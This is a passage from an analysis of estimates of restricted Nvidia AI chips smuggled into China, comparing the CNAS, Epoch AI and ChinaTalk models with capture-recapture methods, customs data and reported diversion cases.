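A more accurate count of vendors would barely narrow the estimate. If the ranges for the number of vendors and for sales per vendor both describe lognormal distributions (bell curves on a logarithmic scale), their product has a 90% range from about 14,000 to 1 million chips a year. If the average number of vendors were known to be exactly 75.5, the range would still run from 15,000 to 906,000. About 90% of the uncertainty, measured on the logarithmic scale, comes from sales per vendor, which listings contain little information about.

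The model also counts a chip twice if one vendor sells it to another. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) cites Chinese financing filings that describe such a chain. According to the filings, a subsidiary of an online liquor seller sold restricted servers to a drone distributor, which rented them to the AI developer Moonshot. Moonshot disputes the filings. If every chip passed through two vendors, 118,000 sales would represent only 59,000 chips.

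### Estimating unseen vendors from two searches

Doubling and halving 70 is a guess about how many vendors the searches missed. Researchers could instead estimate this number from the overlap between two searches. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count fish in a lake.

In this invented example, two teams search for H100 vendors in the same week without sharing their search terms.

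| | Vendors |
|---|---|
| Found by team A | 80 |
| Found by team B | 60 |
| Found by both | 24 |
| Found by at least one team | 116 |

Multiplying the two teams' vendor counts and dividing by the number of vendors both found gives an estimate of 200 vendors (80 × 60 ÷ 24), including 84 that neither team found. Counting only random error, the 95% range is roughly 150 to 245.

The result depends heavily on the rule for matching vendors. If a strict rule matches only 18 of the shared vendors, the estimate rises to 267 (80 × 60 ÷ 18). A loose rule that produces 30 matches gives 160. Vendors who use a different name and phone number on each site therefore make the market look larger than it is.

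The estimate can be far too low if some vendors are much easier to find than others, because both searches will tend to find the same ones. Suppose there are 250 vendors, of whom 50 advertise prominently and have an 80% chance of turning up in each search, while the other 200 are discreet and have a 10% chance. Each search would typically find 40 prominent and 20 discreet vendors. About 34 vendors would turn up in both searches (32 prominent and 2 discreet), giving an estimate of 60 × 60 ÷ 34, or about 106. That would miss more than half of the vendors. The estimate would also leave out vendors who work only in WeChat groups, since they have no chance of turning up in a search of shopping sites.

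Turnover causes the opposite error. In a market that always has 100 vendors, if two searches each find 60% of them and there is no turnover, 36 names appear in both searches and the estimate is correct. If new vendors replace half of the old ones between the searches, only 18 names match and the estimate doubles to 200. This would seriously distort a comparison of the Journal's search of July 2024 with the CNAS search of December, since some of the vendors that Reuters met in 2023 had gone within six months. Searching different sites also reduces the overlap and inflates the estimate.

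There seems to be no published figure for the overlap between the Journal and CNAS lists. An accurate figure would only help count the names offering chips, including fraudulent ones. It would not reduce the much larger uncertainty about sales per vendor.

### Epoch AI's extension of the model

In April 2026, Epoch AI published an estimate of all the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The estimate is in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power. An A100 counts as about 0.3 of an H100, and a B200 as about 2.5.

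Part of the estimate extends the CNAS model of the resale market. Epoch AI kept the range of 38 to 150 vendors for 2024 and widened it to 20 to 200 for 2025 because there was less reporting on vendor numbers. The geometric midpoint falls from 75 to 63, so the larger total for 2025 does not come from assuming more vendors.

Epoch AI's range for sales per vendor is 204 to 12,000 chips a year, which is CNAS's monthly range multiplied by 12. For April to July 2025, when the US had banned the H20, Epoch AI raised the upper limit to a rate of 40,000 a year because of a Financial Times report on one distributor, Gate of the Era. The newspaper reported that the company sold almost $400 million of hardware in those months, about 40% of the $1 billion in trade that it found. Epoch AI converts the $1 billion into about 24,000 chips. At the same average price, Gate of the Era would have sold about 9,600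 chips in a quarter, or 38,000 a year.

Epoch AI also changed how sales vary between vendors. By its account, each run of the CNAS simulation draws one average and applies it to every vendor, so all of them are small or all of them are large. Epoch AI lets vendors differ, with a shared component that raises or lowers all their sales in good and bad years. Three vendors who sell 17, 130 and 1,000 chips a month have a geometric midpoint of 130, but together they sell 1,147, an average of 382 each. In a market with both small and large vendors, the large ones pull up the total. The change also narrows the range of estimates, because unusually large and small vendors partly balance each other within each run.

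Some buyers arrange their own imports instead of using vendors or brokers. Epoch AI judges that between 57% and 96% of smuggled chips go through intermediaries, with a median of 82%, and scales up its estimate to include the rest. Dividing by the median adds 22%. Nobody has measured this share. Epoch AI argues that all the known cases on the export side went through middlemen, though companies that import for themselves are also the least visible.

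The resale model gives a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI's estimate of diversion, based on alleged cases of chips leaving legal supply chains, is about 530,000, with a range from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The diversion figure makes no use of listings, but it relies heavily on two cases. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for roughly 250,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in the table of allegations. Epoch AI discounts these claims, because some may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China, and then scales up the rest on the assumption that investigators have detected about a quarter of all diversion. (Its text gives the 90% range for detection as 10–80%, while a note gives 10–60%.) Taking the middle of each assumption yields about 610,000, reasonably close to the published median:

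| Step | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Supermicro, at three-quarters of the allegation | 106,000 |
| Megaspeed, at half of the missing chips | 55,500 |
| All other cases | 30,000 |
| Total after a 20% discount for inaccurate reports | 153,000 |
| Divided by a detection rate of 25% | 612,000 |

Each unit of computing power in a known case therefore adds about three units to the total. In this rough version, removing Megaspeed would lower the result by almost 180,000. Megaspeed could be removed because Nvidia has since visited more of its warehouses and now says it has identified "substantially" all of the chips. However, Grunewald notes that Nvidia has not said how many it found there.

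Epoch AI combined its resale and diversion results by averaging a random draw from each, which gave a median of 660,000 and a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Averaging draws can raise the median, as Epoch AI acknowledges, which is why the result is high even though the diversion estimate, the lower of the two, had more weight. For example, if two estimates are each equally likely to be 1, 2 or 9, both have a median of 2, but the average of a draw from each has a median of 5, because a single high draw pulls the average up.

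Averaging the two estimates also raises the lower limit to 290,000, which is higher than the lower limit of either one. This is justified only if errors in one estimate tend to cancel errors in the other. A more cautious method would pick one of the two estimates at random in each run. The median would then be between 530,000 and 700,000, probably around 600,000, and the range would be wider.

### Why the three estimates are not independent

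Aqib Zakaria published another estimate in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. The article must be from 2026, since it discusses the charges against Supermicro's co-founder, though Epoch AI dates it to April 2025. The table shows median estimates in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI converted the CNAS figure from a number of chips.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total to the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
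| CNAS | 103,000 | None | None |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000, taken from CNAS | 312,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 |

The estimates for 2024 were unlikely to differ much because they share inputs. ChinaTalk used CNAS's median of 140,000 chips and treated each chip as an H100. On Epoch AI's reading, about a third of them were A100s, so ChinaTalk's total should be closer to 415,000 than 452,000. Epoch AI's resale model for 2024 uses CNAS's ranges for vendors and sales. Epoch AI describes the CNAS model as a strong inspiration and thanks those who made the two earlier estimates for their feedback.

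The CNAS ranges are based on a handful of news reports. If the Journal's reporters had found 35 distributors instead of 70, all three estimates for 2024 would probably be lower. For 2025, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both used the Supermicro allegations and the Financial Times's $1 billion figure. Export Compliance Daily's *$1 Billion of Advanced Nvidia Chips Smuggled to China Earlier This Year* (2025) notes that the newspaper drew that figure from sales contracts, so it does not depend on advertisements.

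Articles can also repeat old counts as if they were current. A Quartz article that discusses events of early 2025 says that more than 70 distributors were marketing restricted chips "as of this month", many of them promising delivery within weeks. Both details closely match the Journal's findings of July 2024 and almost certainly come from the same observation. A reader who took the count as new would conclude that the number of vendors had held steady for a year.

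The estimates also change a lot with each news story. The CNAS paper's median for 2024 is more than ten times the 12,500 chips that the same researchers estimated in October 2023. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 chips after the Supermicro charges.

ChinaTalk's one independent check was on its estimate of China's total computing power, not on the number of smuggled chips. ChinaTalk estimated that China had access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including computing power rented abroad. Nick Corvino, a colleague of Zakaria's, separately estimated the total from the needs of Chinese AI models and got almost the same number. Smuggled chips make up only 16% of the total, so halving the smuggled amount would lower the total by 8% and doubling it would raise the total by 16%. Either change is well within the error of both methods.

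Customs data offer a check that doesn't rely on vendors. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an Epoch AI analysis by Juniewicz, compares Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap would correspond to about 80,000 chips at roughly $40,000 each, the average price implied by Epoch AI's conversion of the Financial Times figure.

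That is a sixth of the 466,000 chips in Epoch AI's central estimate, but it covers only one of several known routes, so the two estimates are compatible. The gap between Chinese and Malaysian trade records may also have innocent causes. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they think the goods are going. A Malaysian-made server that travels through Singapore can therefore appear in China's imports from Malaysia but not in Malaysia's exports to China.

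### Deals that never reach a listing

The errors in these estimates run in both directions.

| Source of error | Estimate of chips on offer | Estimate of yearly sales |
|---|---|---|
| Fake or inflated posts | Too high | Too high, if fake vendors are in the count |
| Several brokers offering one lot | Too high | Too high |
| Vendors selling to each other | Little effect | Too high |
| Vendors on unsearched sites or in private chats | Too low | Too low |
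| Large private deals | Too low | Too low |

False listings can inflate the estimate by at most 98,400 chips, the total from all 132 listings. There is no such limit on how many chips the estimate misses by leaving out private deals, and some of the alleged deals are very large. According to The Wire China, a ring that American prosecutors are pursuing in Texas sought to smuggle about 7,000 chips, as many as a vendor who sells 200 a year would sell in 35 years. Two of the defendants have pleaded not guilty.

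The largest reported operation is many times bigger. The Information's *How Jensen Huang’s Yearslong Ties to Alice Huang Enabled $7 Billion-Plus Nvidia* links Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, to shipments of chips worth at least $7.5 billion. Citing the article, Grunewald reports that the Chinese companies involved moved about 240,000 restricted chips into China, according to two people who know Alice Huang. Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI* reports that most were H100s and H200s.

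If this is right, one network moved more than twice as many chips as all the CNAS listings advertised, and over half as many as Epoch AI's central estimate for the whole trade through 2025. But the claim rests on two people's accounts, and some of the chips may be ones Megaspeed bought. EconoTimes' *Nvidia chips worth at least $7.5 billion reach China, YTN reports* (2026) cautions that the network supplied either chips or access to their computing power. The broadcast it summarises did not establish how much hardware physically reached China.

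The New York Times found that nearly 400 servers with restricted chips had gone to companies in Inner Mongolia, Shanghai and Anhui with ties to Alice Huang and her family. Its reporters matched serial numbers in loan filings with records on the websites of Supermicro and Gigabyte, according to The Straits Times' *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026). Most of the servers held H100s or H200s, and 28 had Blackwell chips. At eight GPUs per server, 400 servers would contain 3,200 GPUs, so the documents support just over 1% of the reported 240,000. A search of Taobao or Tieba would probably not have found these servers, because the companies had apparently bought them for their own data centres.

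Epoch AI's 82% figure does not fully correct for such deals. It adds chips that end users import themselves, but leaves out those sold by intermediaries who never post listings, such as a broker who sells thousands of servers to a few regular customers. The remaining 18% of the 700,000 resale estimate is 126,000 H100-equivalents, about half of what this one network is said to have moved.

Large deals are often easier to spot at the point where the chips leave the legal supply chain. In the Supermicro case, a Bangkok company called OBON reportedly received about $2.5 billion of servers. Grunewald points out that the servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, while Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total. Comparing a customer's purchases with its available electricity can therefore expose a diversion that no Chinese seller has advertised.

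At the other extreme, a researcher can count only chips that appear in official records. Besides the 56 chips it found in university procurement records, C4ADS identified 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, enough for perhaps 350 chips at $40,000 each. C4ADS says its findings "almost certainly understate the true volume". They provide a useful minimum, about a thousand times smaller than Epoch AI's central estimate.

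Nvidia has called the smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents is about 3% of global AI computing power, which would fit that description, but it would be roughly a third of China's AI computing power.
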